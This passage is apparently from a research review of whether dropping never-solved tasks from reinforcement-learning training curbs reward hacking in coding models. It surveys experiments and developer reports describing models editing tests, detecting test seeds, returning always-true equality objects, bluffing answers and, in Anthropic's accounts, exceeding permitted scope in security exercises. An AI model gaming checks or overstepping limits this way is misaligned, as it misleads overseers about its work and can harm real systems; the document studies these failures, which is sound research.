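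These rates depend on which model attacks and whether it can see the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found hacks for 57.8% of the 49 tasks on average over three runs, and for 32.0% when it could not see the fix. Some of the patches that differ from the correct fix may also be acceptable alternatives. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the two models' rates with the fix visible drop to 8.2% and 21.8%. A model in training doesn't see the correct fix and isn't told to cheat, so the attack results show what the tests allow, not how often a model would find these hacks during training.

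Data from ordinary attempts is closer to the training situation. Rajan checked 873 patches used to train an open coding model that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and a second review put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. One patch contained code to detect the random seeds used in the tests and look up the answers in a table. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a lower rate, with four of 216 passing patches wrong, on debugging tasks derived from programming contests, whose tests are meant to catch subtle mistakes.

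The share of passes that are wrong can be much higher on the hardest tasks than on average across a collection. If wrong answers pass in 0.5% of attempts, they make up under 1% of passes on a task the model solves 60% of the time, half on a task it solves 0.5% of the time, and all on an unsolvable task. Zhang and colleagues found in their SWE-Gym audit that this share varied less with difficulty, so the chance that an attempt passes with a wrong answer probably also varies between tasks.

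A filter that favors tasks with higher pass rates might also favor tasks with loopholes. The June audit seemed to support this, because 134 benchmark submissions scored 14.1 points higher on hackable tasks than on others of similar difficulty. In the November version, however, Rajan found a gap at least that large in about 8% of randomly chosen sets of equally difficult tasks. The gap was 28.6 points for tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack, but most of it reflected whether any patch could pass the tests. A modest gap remained when these tasks were compared with other passable tasks. Hackability is thus probably linked to pass rates, but only weakly, and the link doesn't show that the submissions cheated.

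### What training records leave out

A developer cannot be sure of spotting false passes from the grader's verdicts alone, for instance by looking for sudden jumps in reward. Moya and colleagues prove that training with hacks and training without them can leave the same records. Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't help to find them. For any single accepted answer, every method of guessing from the records whether it is correct must be wrong at least half the time under some division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks.

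The proof assumes that the grader stays fixed and that the developer has no other information about correctness, such as an understanding of the bug report. Moya and colleagues also assume that the grader accepts every correct answer, which real graders don't do. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found graders rejecting correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. The proof holds without this assumption, since dropping it only adds to the uncertainty in the records. But the zeros may then be wrong too, which is why some developers have judges examine groups in which every attempt failed.

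A trusted grader can supply the missing information by checking answers individually. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the ordinary grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and the wrong beginning. After GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, although only 2.2% were correct. When training also used accurate checks of every accepted answer to correct its updates, 97.2% of answers were correct. With checks on a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. These checks were always right, but such reliable checks are rare for software tasks.

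Checking accepted answers matters most for tasks near the zero-pass cutoff, and these tasks also take the least work to check because they have few accepted answers. If 1,000 tasks each have one pass in 16 attempts, a developer needs to check 1,000 of the 16,000 answers. If a task's only pass is a hack, its corrected pass count is zero and the filter can drop it.

Held-out tests, which the model never trains against, can automate part of this work. An answer that fails a valid held-out test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a hack that those tests also miss. The tests also need checking, since 61.9% of the new tests Rajan had a model write to block known exploits failed on the correct fix. A model judge could not replace running the tests. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it approved a test as blocking an exploit and running the test could check that verdict. Rajan ran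 each candidate test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and obtained tests that accept only the correct fix for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

The bound for a run of failures also applies to these checks. If a developer inspects 20 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no hacks, up to 14% of accepted answers could still be hacks. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 checks with no hacks. The result holds only for the version of the model that produced the answers.

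## Controlled training runs that vary task difficulty

If unsolved tasks promote hacking, a model trained on easier tasks should hack less often, or start later, even with the same loophole open. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by training small open models in environments with a loophole the researchers had chosen. Because they knew what the hack looked like, they could count hacks directly instead of inferring them from the grader's verdicts.

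### Three sets of programming problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. A flaw in the environment let the model interfere with its own grading, so a wrong program could earn as much as a correct one. The prompt did not encourage the model to use the flaw.

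Before training, the researchers had the model attempt each problem 16 times and used the results to build three training sets of 992 problems each.

| Set | Average starting success | Which problems it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | Problems the model did not solve every time |
| Medium | 38% | A random sample of the whole pool |
| Easy | 49% | The 992 easiest problems in the pool |

Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, so each problem came up six or seven times. The researchers trained with GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation, and repeated each run ten times with the problems in a different order. They counted a run as hacking once attempts that exploited the flaw outnumbered correct ones.

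With no safeguard against hacking, all ten runs on the hard set hacked, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easy set, a delay that is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The difference in the number of hacking runs is weaker evidence, because all four runs that didn't hack would fall in the same set about 9% of the time even if difficulty made no difference.

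To check whether easier problems only delay hacking until after training ends, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy-set runs to 800 steps. Hacking rates and test performance barely changed in any run, and the clean runs stayed clean. Hacking could still begin later, since a rare hack can stay at a very low rate for most of a run before it increases rapidly.

The researchers also tested the trained models with the flaw closed, on 238 problems from the same pool as the hard set. Models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of them than models trained on the hard set. This may not mean that easy problems teach more, because hacking damages honest performance and the easy-set models had hacked less or started later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini, which also has about four billion parameters, solved 15.2% of LeetCode test problems after training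 without a loophole and 1.2% after training with one. Separating the two explanations would require training on each set with the flaw closed.

Results from two other tasks were mixed. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues replaced 1,000 hard questions (25% initial success rate) with 1,000 easier ones (56%). They improved their safeguards at the same time, and both changes contributed to the resulting drop in hacking.

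In the other task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, so the model learned to invent them. Replacing the 500 hardest of 1,496 biographies with easier ones raised the average starting reward from 1.28 to 1.53. But in runs with one of the two safeguards, the easier data made hacking slightly worse. One possible reason is that biographies have no equivalent of a zero-pass task. The model earns some honest reward on nearly every biography and can always earn more by adding invented details, however famous the person is.

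### Removing hard problems or adding easy ones

The easy LeetCode set leaves out the hardest problems and includes problems that the model already solved every time, which the hard set excludes. Because all the sets are the same size, an easier problem replaced each hard one that was left out. A zero-pass filter only removes problems, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of such a filter.

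The averages also don't show how many zero-pass tasks each set contained. A starting success rate of 20% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in five, or that it never solves almost four-fifths of the problems and nearly always solves the rest. Comparing the medium set with the easy set doesn't isolate the effect of removing hard problems either. The medium set is a random sample, so it keeps its share of the hardest problems, but moving from it to the easy set both removes hard problems and adds easy ones.

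The two changes could reduce hacking in different ways. Removing zero-pass tasks eliminates the groups in which a lone hack is reinforced most strongly, while adding easy tasks creates groups in which a hack competes with many correct answers. Easy tasks also slow training because they produce more zero-variance groups. This slowdown could explain part of the 70-step delay, but it probably doesn't explain the runs that stayed clean for 800 steps.

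Two further experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* help separate these effects. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B trained on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole. In the first ten steps, both models often tried to rewrite the tests but mostly failed, because their own code could not pass the tests they wrote. They then turned to honest solutions for about 15 steps before returning to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

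The first experiment replaced medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. This experiment has the same confound as the LeetCode sets, but its result suggests that how hard a problem is for a given model matters more than its difficulty label.

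The second experiment kept the problems the same and limited how many correct attempts could influence each update. Each step produced 256 attempts, and the limit ranged from 50 correct attempts down to 10. With lower limits, both models had a shorter honest period and started hacking successfully sooner. Making honest reward scarcer can therefore speed up hacking even when the problems don't change.

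If the filter deletes zero-pass tasks and the batch size stays the same, the model trains on solvable tasks more often. For example, if 30% of a training set is zero-pass, removing those tasks makes each solvable one come up 43% more often per step. The extra attempts, rather than the deletion itself, produce more honest successes, but they also give the model more chances to find loopholes. A study of the filter would therefore have to separate the effect of removing tasks from the effect of training on the remaining tasks more often.

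Partial credit can also reduce a hack's advantage without changing the problems. Wong and colleagues rewarded each attempt for the share of tests it passed, instead of only when it passed them all. Partly correct attempts at a hard problem then received some reward, which raised the group's average. As the theory predicts, the first 50 hacks in each run received a smaller advantage on average. But a reduction of this size did not prevent hacking. Onset came only slightly later, a difference that could be chance, and the final amount of hacking was almost the same.

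Difficulty can also affect how often a model tries to hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this without training, using the word game Wordle and two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Five models played ten games at each of five difficulty levels, with loopholes available throughout. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. If the same holds during training, hard tasks produce more hacks to reinforce and fewer honest answers to compete with them.

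### A planted keyword

A much simpler experiment made the hack a single word. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, describes it in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, wrote short texts under rules that a program could check. For example, a text about the benefits of exercise had to have exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. The model also earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The reward was

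$$R = (1-w)V + wH$$

where *V* is the score for following the rules, *H* is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the bonus. The researchers kept the bonus and the writing prompts the same but varied how many rules counted and how the model earned credit for them. They trained for 100 steps and recorded when half of the texts contained the keyword.

| How the rules counted | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained the keyword |
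|---|---|---|
| All rules had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the model could make no progress on the visible task, and slowest when it could improve gradually. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients. Each attempt gives only a little information about how to change the model. Much of that information concerns the rules when some attempts follow them better than others, but when all attempts score the same on the rules, only the keyword distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

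Under GRPO, this effect can be strong even when the bonus is small. If *w* is 0.2, all 16 texts in a group have a visible score of 0, and only one contains the keyword, that text gets an advantage of 3.87. This is the same advantage a lone hack gets in a group of 16 when the other attempts all fail. If the visible scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the keyword, the keyword text's average advantage falls to about 1.1.

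In a related test, the researchers added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation. The rule also made the visible task harder, because many ordinary words contain a "v". The visible score stopped rising, and the model used the forbidden keyword more than before. Tests that contradict a task description may have a similar effect, since they lower the reward an honest attempt can earn but not the reward a hack can earn.

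The hack's fast spread on tasks that were too easy probably doesn't carry over to ordinary unit tests. In this experiment, adding "silver" could raise the reward of a text that already followed every rule. When unit tests give a reward of 0 or 1, a hack can't score higher than a correct answer, so it has no advantage when every other attempt succeeds. The result for the unreachable task is more relevant, because the model could improve its reward on that task only through the hidden bonus.

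Prime Intellect also tested how rare a hack can be at the start of training and still become common. In a separate experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about one story every five steps at 128 stories per step, and reached 47.7% by step 100. These results support the concern that a hack too rare to show up in screening can still dominate training, although the experiment tested no word rarer than "Tuesday".

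The experiment is cheap and quick, at about 64 cents and 30 minutes per run, but it greatly simplifies the problem. Using a word takes no skill, whereas a model has to discover how to fool a set of tests. The table gives one number per setting and does not show how much repeated runs vary, so a difference such as 51 versus 58 steps may mean little. The settings also changed the difficulty of the whole training set, so they show what happens when every task is too hard to solve, but not whether a few such tasks in an otherwise solvable set would have much effect.

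### When honest skill outruns bluffing

In the experiments so far, difficulty was mostly a property of the training set. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, instead measured how often a model's honest attempts succeed and asked how high that rate must be for the model to stay honest through training.

One of their tasks asks a model whether a short Python program is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns a fixed payment *b*, and nobody checks the answer. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays *r* with probability *p*, or *pr* on average. In a group of *n* attempts with *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* honest attempts, the expected advantages are

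$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{honest}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

Training favors honesty when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffing when it is below 1. For example, one of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its honest attempts. With *b* set at 0.3, *r* had to be at least 0.41 for training to favor honesty. These formulas subtract the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models the same way.

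They tested the rule in seven combinations of task and model, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four combinations used logic puzzles, two used Python programs, and one used school mathematics problems where the model could earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, although in some Python runs honesty first fell almost to zero and had only partly recovered when training ended.

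When the ratio was below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. It earned *b* if it claimed the statement followed but gave no valid proof. To earn *r* for saying the statement did not follow, it had to list everything that did. Training on checked answers made the model's honest attempts more accurate, which raised *p* and therefore the ratio.

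To isolate this improvement, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, whether or not they were valid, as often as the checker would have rewarded them at the start. Both therefore gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded getting better. For the puzzles with two-step proofs, a run counted as surviving if the model answered honestly on at least 60% of test puzzles where bluffing was possible, and as collapsing if it did so on 20% or fewer.

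| Starting *pr*/*b* | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | All runs collapsed | The one run collapsed |
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 survived, the other ended at 35% | The one run collapsed |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 survived, at 68–85% | 4 of 4 collapsed |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 survived, at 94–96% | The one run survived, at 87% |

At a starting ratio of 0.95, the model's success rate had to rise from 0.77 to about 0.81 for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing. It eventually reached 0.86 or 0.87. Meanwhile, honesty fell before recovering, dropping to 6% in one run. Nearly all of the rise in success rate came from better answers, with only about one point of a 12-point gain coming from the model attempting easier puzzles.

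Puzzles with three-step proofs were harder, and the model started with a success rate of 0.66. At a ratio of 0.92, its skill passed the required level between steps 20 and 40, but by then honest answers were becoming rare. In three runs, honesty fell to 4–15% by step 40 and had recovered to only 20–47% by step 160. With the lottery, honesty ended at almost zero. Before these runs, Bottman and Oblomkov had given each run using the checker a 4–13% chance of surviving.

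The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training on the two-step puzzles, was still good at separating the two kinds after honesty collapsed. The model had learned to give the answer that earned reward, which resembles test gaming more than forgetting.

For a zero-pass task, *p* is 0, so a bluff that earns any reward does better than an honest attempt. But the rule also suggests that removing such tasks won't be enough to prevent hacking. Unit tests usually give a hack the same reward as a correct solution, so *r* equals *b* and the ratio is *p*. A hack that always works would therefore earn more on average than an honest attempt on every task the model sometimes fails, including one it solves 80% of the time.

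This advantage does not always lead to hacking. In the LeetCode experiment, four runs stayed clean even though the average starting success on the easy set was only 49%, probably because a working hack never became common enough to spread. The failed early hacks in *From Rebound to Remedy* fit this explanation, since a hack that often fails has less of an advantage, or none.

One run in *Honesty Is a Race* removed a whole category of tasks and left the rest unchanged. The Python training set contained both buggy and correct programs. Learning to answer "correct" on the correct programs also made the model give that answer more often on buggy ones. With both kinds in training and a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model recognized fell from 66% to 0, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs, the model recognized 92% of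 buggy programs by step 10 and all of them by step 20. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

That run removed tasks that were not hard, so it doesn't measure the effect of a zero-pass filter. It does show that tasks can restrain a model's behavior in ways that developers can see only after removing them. A developer who deletes a group of tasks should therefore keep testing the model on them.

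Honesty can also improve if a model builds skill before it faces a tempting reward. The researchers first trained the model on the three-step puzzles and rewarded only checked answers, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then used the same reward values that had given the original model a starting ratio of 0.92. The better-trained model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78–82%. A task that promotes bluffing early in training may therefore be much safer later, which is a reason to set hard tasks aside rather than delete them.

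These numbers do not transfer directly to other training setups. Most settings had only one or two runs, and every code setting had one. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, should also move the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold for the two-step puzzles would fall from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they did not test this in training.

### The missing comparison

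In most of these experiments, hacking spread sooner or further when honest attempts earned much less reward than the hack. This pattern appeared across different tasks, models and ways of changing difficulty, which makes it more plausible that tasks the model never solves contribute to hacking. However, none of the experiments compared training on the same task set with and without those tasks.

The experiments also have a loophole throughout the training set, or at least across a large class of tasks. Removing the unsolved LeetCode problems, for example, would leave the same loophole in all the others. In ordinary training sets, only some tasks have flaws. A filter could remove much of the opportunity to hack if the flawed tasks are mostly the unsolved ones, but much less if solvable tasks have just as many flaws. The models had at most about four billion parameters, so the experiments also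 don't show whether a larger model would find loopholes on solvable tasks often enough to make the filter irrelevant.

A direct test could use the hard LeetCode set and its existing loophole. One group of runs would train on all 992 problems. A second would omit those that the model never solved honestly in, say, 128 attempts. A third would omit the same number of problems at random, to show the effect of a smaller set. Comparing the groups after equal numbers of steps, and again after equal numbers of visits to the problems they share, would separate the effect of removing problems from the effect of extra practice on solvable ones. All runs should use random order because order alone can change the result. *SimHack* found that hacking began earlier with easy-first training than with many alternatives.

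The researchers would also need to test the final models on the omitted problems. Tests with the loophole open would show whether hacking learned on other problems carries over to these, and tests with it closed would show whether the models had missed something they could have learned.

Ten runs per group would probably be too few. With 20 per group, if all 20 runs hacked in one group and 12 in another, the same proportions as in the LeetCode experiment, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. One LeetCode run takes Wong and colleagues 8 to 12 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, so three groups of 20 runs would need about 600 chip-hours, plus time for screening and final tests.

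## What model developers report from production training

The controlled experiments used small models and loopholes the researchers had chosen. Developers of large models train on many thousands of tasks and have to find the flaws in them. In 2026, several developers described how they handle tasks that no attempt solves. Their reports come from full-scale training, but few compare runs with and without such tasks.

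### Anthropic's environment freeze

Anthropic makes the most direct statement in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), published after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic has found that training environments (tasks with their sandbox, tools and grader) contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior if they are vulnerable to cheating or impossible to solve without it. A model that the company deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments later attacked simulated systems outside its sandbox. Anthropic published no figure for impossible environments alone, so outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of solvable tasks with loopholes.

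By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the owners of each environment tested and repaired it. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned each one to training only after it had been fixed and had passed review again.

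Unlike a zero-pass filter, this policy of repairing defects can keep a sound task that the model never solves. It also requires removing a task that the model often solves if the tests have a loophole, though a flagged task can return after repair. The 10% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks were impossible, and it probably understates the number of flawed environments, because human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags and the monitors missed other flaws.

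The freeze doesn't provide a clean before-and-after comparison either, because in the same period Anthropic introduced a common specification for rewards and new protections against accidentally training on the model's private reasoning. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those that occurred, but it has not tested either idea by repeating a production run without the controls.

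Fixing an environment also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit on tasks that did mention one. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without the habit, and changed the environments before continuing.

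### Impossible tasks in tests of finished models

Anthropic also asks outside organizations that test its models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. If a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way to finish and may go beyond the limits of the exercise.

In October 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured a similar tendency in coding models with *ImpossibleBench*. They took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and real software repairs from SWE-bench, and had a model change the tests to contradict the task description. A "one-off" variant changes a single expected value, so a test that required the answer 4 might now require 5. A "conflicting" variant keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so no ordinary program can pass both. For SWE-bench, they removed any variant that the original fix or the unchanged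 code could still pass. They instructed models in the prompt to follow the description, so every pass was a hack.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or an object whose equality check always returned true. One way to pass conflicting tests was to count the calls to a function and return a different answer each time.

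These rates depended heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on impossible tasks. Their results show that models game tests they can't pass honestly, but this behavior could have come from loopholes in solvable training tasks, from impossible tasks or from somewhere else. Reflection AI's warning about impossible questions is also about hacking during evaluation. If a developer trained on such tasks and the model cheated on 54% of attempts, nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain a hack for GRPO to reinforce. However,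 cheating fell almost to zero when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as many training environments do.

Newer models still misbehave on tasks without a legitimate solution. In September 2026, Anthropic re-created one of its security incidents as a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

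Anthropic then searched its training for the origin of one part of this behavior, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real, and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in some attempts during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Removing impossible tasks is therefore at most one possible reason the newer models do better.

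### Finding out why every attempt failed

A developer who wants to remove only defective tasks has to know why the model failed. Reflection AI used judge models called "task-health judges" for this when training its Beam model. When every attempt in a group failed, these judges investigated whether the task was truly difficult, its description was underspecified, its environment was broken or the grading had failed. Other judges checked whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

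Some checks run before training can help distinguish flawed tasks from hard ones. For software tasks, one judge looked for requirements in the tests that the description did not justify. Where practical, it also wrote a different solution that fitted the description and ran the tests on it. If the tests rejected that solution, the task was ambiguous, however hard it had looked. For questions taken from science forums, a model compared several attempts with the reference answer. When several attempts agreed with one another but contradicted the reference, this suggested that the reference was wrong.

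With these and other filters, Reflection AI reduced a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million. It did not publish how often the task-health judges chose each explanation or how often they were right, so readers can't tell what share of its all-fail groups came from defects. It also counted a task as too hard if all or most attempts in a group failed, so the filters probably removed some sound tasks along with the broken ones.

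Sound tasks can be worth keeping because their difficulty for the model changes during training. The model reliably solved about 10% of Beam's competitive programming problems at the start and about 70% by the end. The report does not show how many of those problems the model never solved at the start.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large open models, describes a check that covers tasks at every pass rate. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then receives all four attempts, along with the task description, the tests and the reference fix. It first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. A failed attempt that looks correct suggests the tests are too strict, and a passing attempt that looks wrong suggests they are too weak. If all four attempts fail and the auditor also judges them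 wrong, the zero pass rate is not evidence of a defect in the task.

Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times before and after applying the reference fix, to find tasks whose results changed by chance. A separate "hack agent" searched the prepared environments for leaked solutions and other shortcuts, and found many that the developers had never seen during training. The developers closed these and reran the agent until it found no working exploit in any environment. Reflection AI used a similar agent on its terminal tasks but deleted every task the agent hacked. *K2-Horizon* also describes a judge that inspects attempts before an environment enters training.

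During training, *MiMo-V2.6* discards groups in which all 16 attempts pass or all fail. This filter alone would keep a group with 15 failures and one hack. But for most coding tasks, a grader model also examines the attempts in each mixed group. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the system computes the advantages. When the only passing attempt is such a hack, all 16 rewards become zero and the group produces no update. Reflection AI gives a detected hack the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

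Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout Xiaomi's training runs. With about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still be up to 500 hacks in a step. The 2% figure excludes hacks the grader missed, which matter most for training because the grader removes the reward from those it confirms. Xiaomi also had no comparison run without the screening, so the low rate does not show which safeguard worked or how much hacking would have occurred without any of them.

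### Published pass-rate thresholds

Several developers state the pass rate a task needs to enter training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system for training agents and includes such a rule for a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-9B. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the methods Xiaomi used to produce coding tasks. The table compares these rules with others.

| Source | Attempts per task | Tasks kept | Reason given |
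|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Lightning v1.0* | 4, by Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed results | Other tasks give little training signal |
| Ye and colleagues | "Several", by a frontier model | Mixed results | Uniform results may reflect difficulty or defects |
| *ProgAgent* | Attempts at each of several task sizes | Pass rate above 0 and below 0.8 at every size | Suitable difficulty |
| Reflection AI, terminal tasks | *k*, by a strong model | At least one success | A practical check that tasks are solvable |
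| Reflection AI, web search | Strong and weak models compared | Strong model at least 12.5 points better, or weak model never succeeds | Questions should carry a reward signal |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 16, during training | Mixed results | Every group should contribute to learning |

None of these developers says it set its pass-rate threshold to reduce reward hacking. Ye and colleagues come closest, since the defects they mention include weak tests. But they acknowledge that a uniform result does not reveal its cause, and they look for leaks and faulty tests in separate steps. Most of these projects use the pass-rate rule mainly to get a useful training signal, and use other checks to deal with cheating.

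With only four attempts per task, a screen like the one in *Agent Lightning v1.0* will drop many tasks that the model can sometimes solve. The choice of screening model also matters. *Agent Lightning v1.0* screened tasks with the model it was about to train, whereas Ye and colleagues screened with a frontier model and then trained MiMo-V2.5. MiMo-V2.5 initially solved only 35% of a separate sample from the same collection, so their training set may contain many tasks that it never solved. Under Reflection AI's web-search rule, a zero from the weak model is a reason to keep a question. Taken literally, the rule would also keep a question that neither model can answer, so Reflection AI depends on its other checks to remove impossible ones.

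A threshold applied once before training also becomes outdated. In one setup in *LEGO-RL*, the share of groups of eight attempts with equal rewards rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last. The share of groups in which every attempt failed went down, but the share in which every attempt succeeded went up by more.

### Comparisons with and without filtering

Developers' reports can show that screening is practical at a large scale and which defects it finds. But the developers introduced several safeguards together, without a control group, so the reports can't show how much removing impossible tasks reduces hacking. Their logs may already contain some of the missing information. Xiaomi, for example, could calculate what share of confirmed hacks came from groups of attempts with no honest success. A large share would suggest that the zero-pass filter can remove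 much of the reward for hacking, while a small share would point to loopholes in solvable tasks. This calculation would not require another training run, but it would not show whether habits learned on one task spread to others.

A few reports include comparisons. Ye and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.5 on their 5,545 filtered tasks and, in a separate run, on about 8,000 tasks from before filtering. Training on the filtered set gave scores 4.59 percentage points higher on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and 0.59 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Even training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave better results than training on the 8,000. But the 8,000 tasks had also not been through environment cleaning, repeated test runs or the search for leaks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the pass-rate rule. The comparison also does not measure hacking.

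Xiaomi compared training runs with and without its grader for coding attempts. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, models trained without the grader increasingly used workarounds to pass tests, such as suppressing errors, relaxing validation and changing settings only for the evaluation. The difference came from judging individual attempts rather than dropping tasks, and this method also works on tasks the model often solves.

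The clearest test of a pass-rate filter is a SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues at AMD and several universities. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original set contained 77 tasks that the model had failed in all eight screening attempts. The filtered set replaced those 77 with tasks that the model sometimes solved. A third set contained audited tasks of the same difficulty as the original set, but excluded tasks whose tests were known to reject correct solutions.

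Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original set. Models trained on the filtered set did no better on average than those trained on the original. Of the 77 never-solved tasks, 57 had a test that rejected correct fixes, but these tasks almost never produced a group with mixed rewards, so removing them changed little. The filter kept flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups that did affect training.

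During training, the model began to earn reward on the never-solved tasks that the audit had cleared, while those it had found flawed stayed unsolved. A filter that drops every task with zero passes would have removed both kinds. Zhang and colleagues released a collection of 1,087 tasks that includes 138 never-solved ones. Only 184 of 588 attempts to fix a task's description passed the researchers' checks, so a policy of readmitting tasks only after repair may permanently exclude many of them.

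Zhang and colleagues measured test scores but did not count deliberate hacks. Across the three runs on the original set, the model made about 3,400 attempts at the flawed never-solved tasks and almost never earned a reward, so these tasks can't have taught it much test gaming. The model could not see the tests, which probably made them harder to game. A stronger model, or one that could read and edit its tests, might have found hacks on the same tasks.

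## Learning experiments on tasks the model never solves

Dropping a task that the model never solves can reduce what the model learns, both at the next update and over the whole run. The loss over the whole run also includes what the model might have learned from the task later, once it could solve it. Most of the evidence that dropping these tasks does little harm to learning concerns the next update, while most of the evidence that the tasks are valuable comes from longer runs or from changes to the training method. Nearly all of the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and programming puzzles, and few of these experiments counted reward hacks.

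### The cost today

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 190 MATH problems for which all 512 screening attempts had earned the same reward. The advantage vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the updates, so training mostly held the model in place. The 190 problems include some that the model always solved, but this doesn't matter here because the result is a check on GRPO's arithmetic, which gives zero advantage whenever all attempts at a problem earn the same reward.

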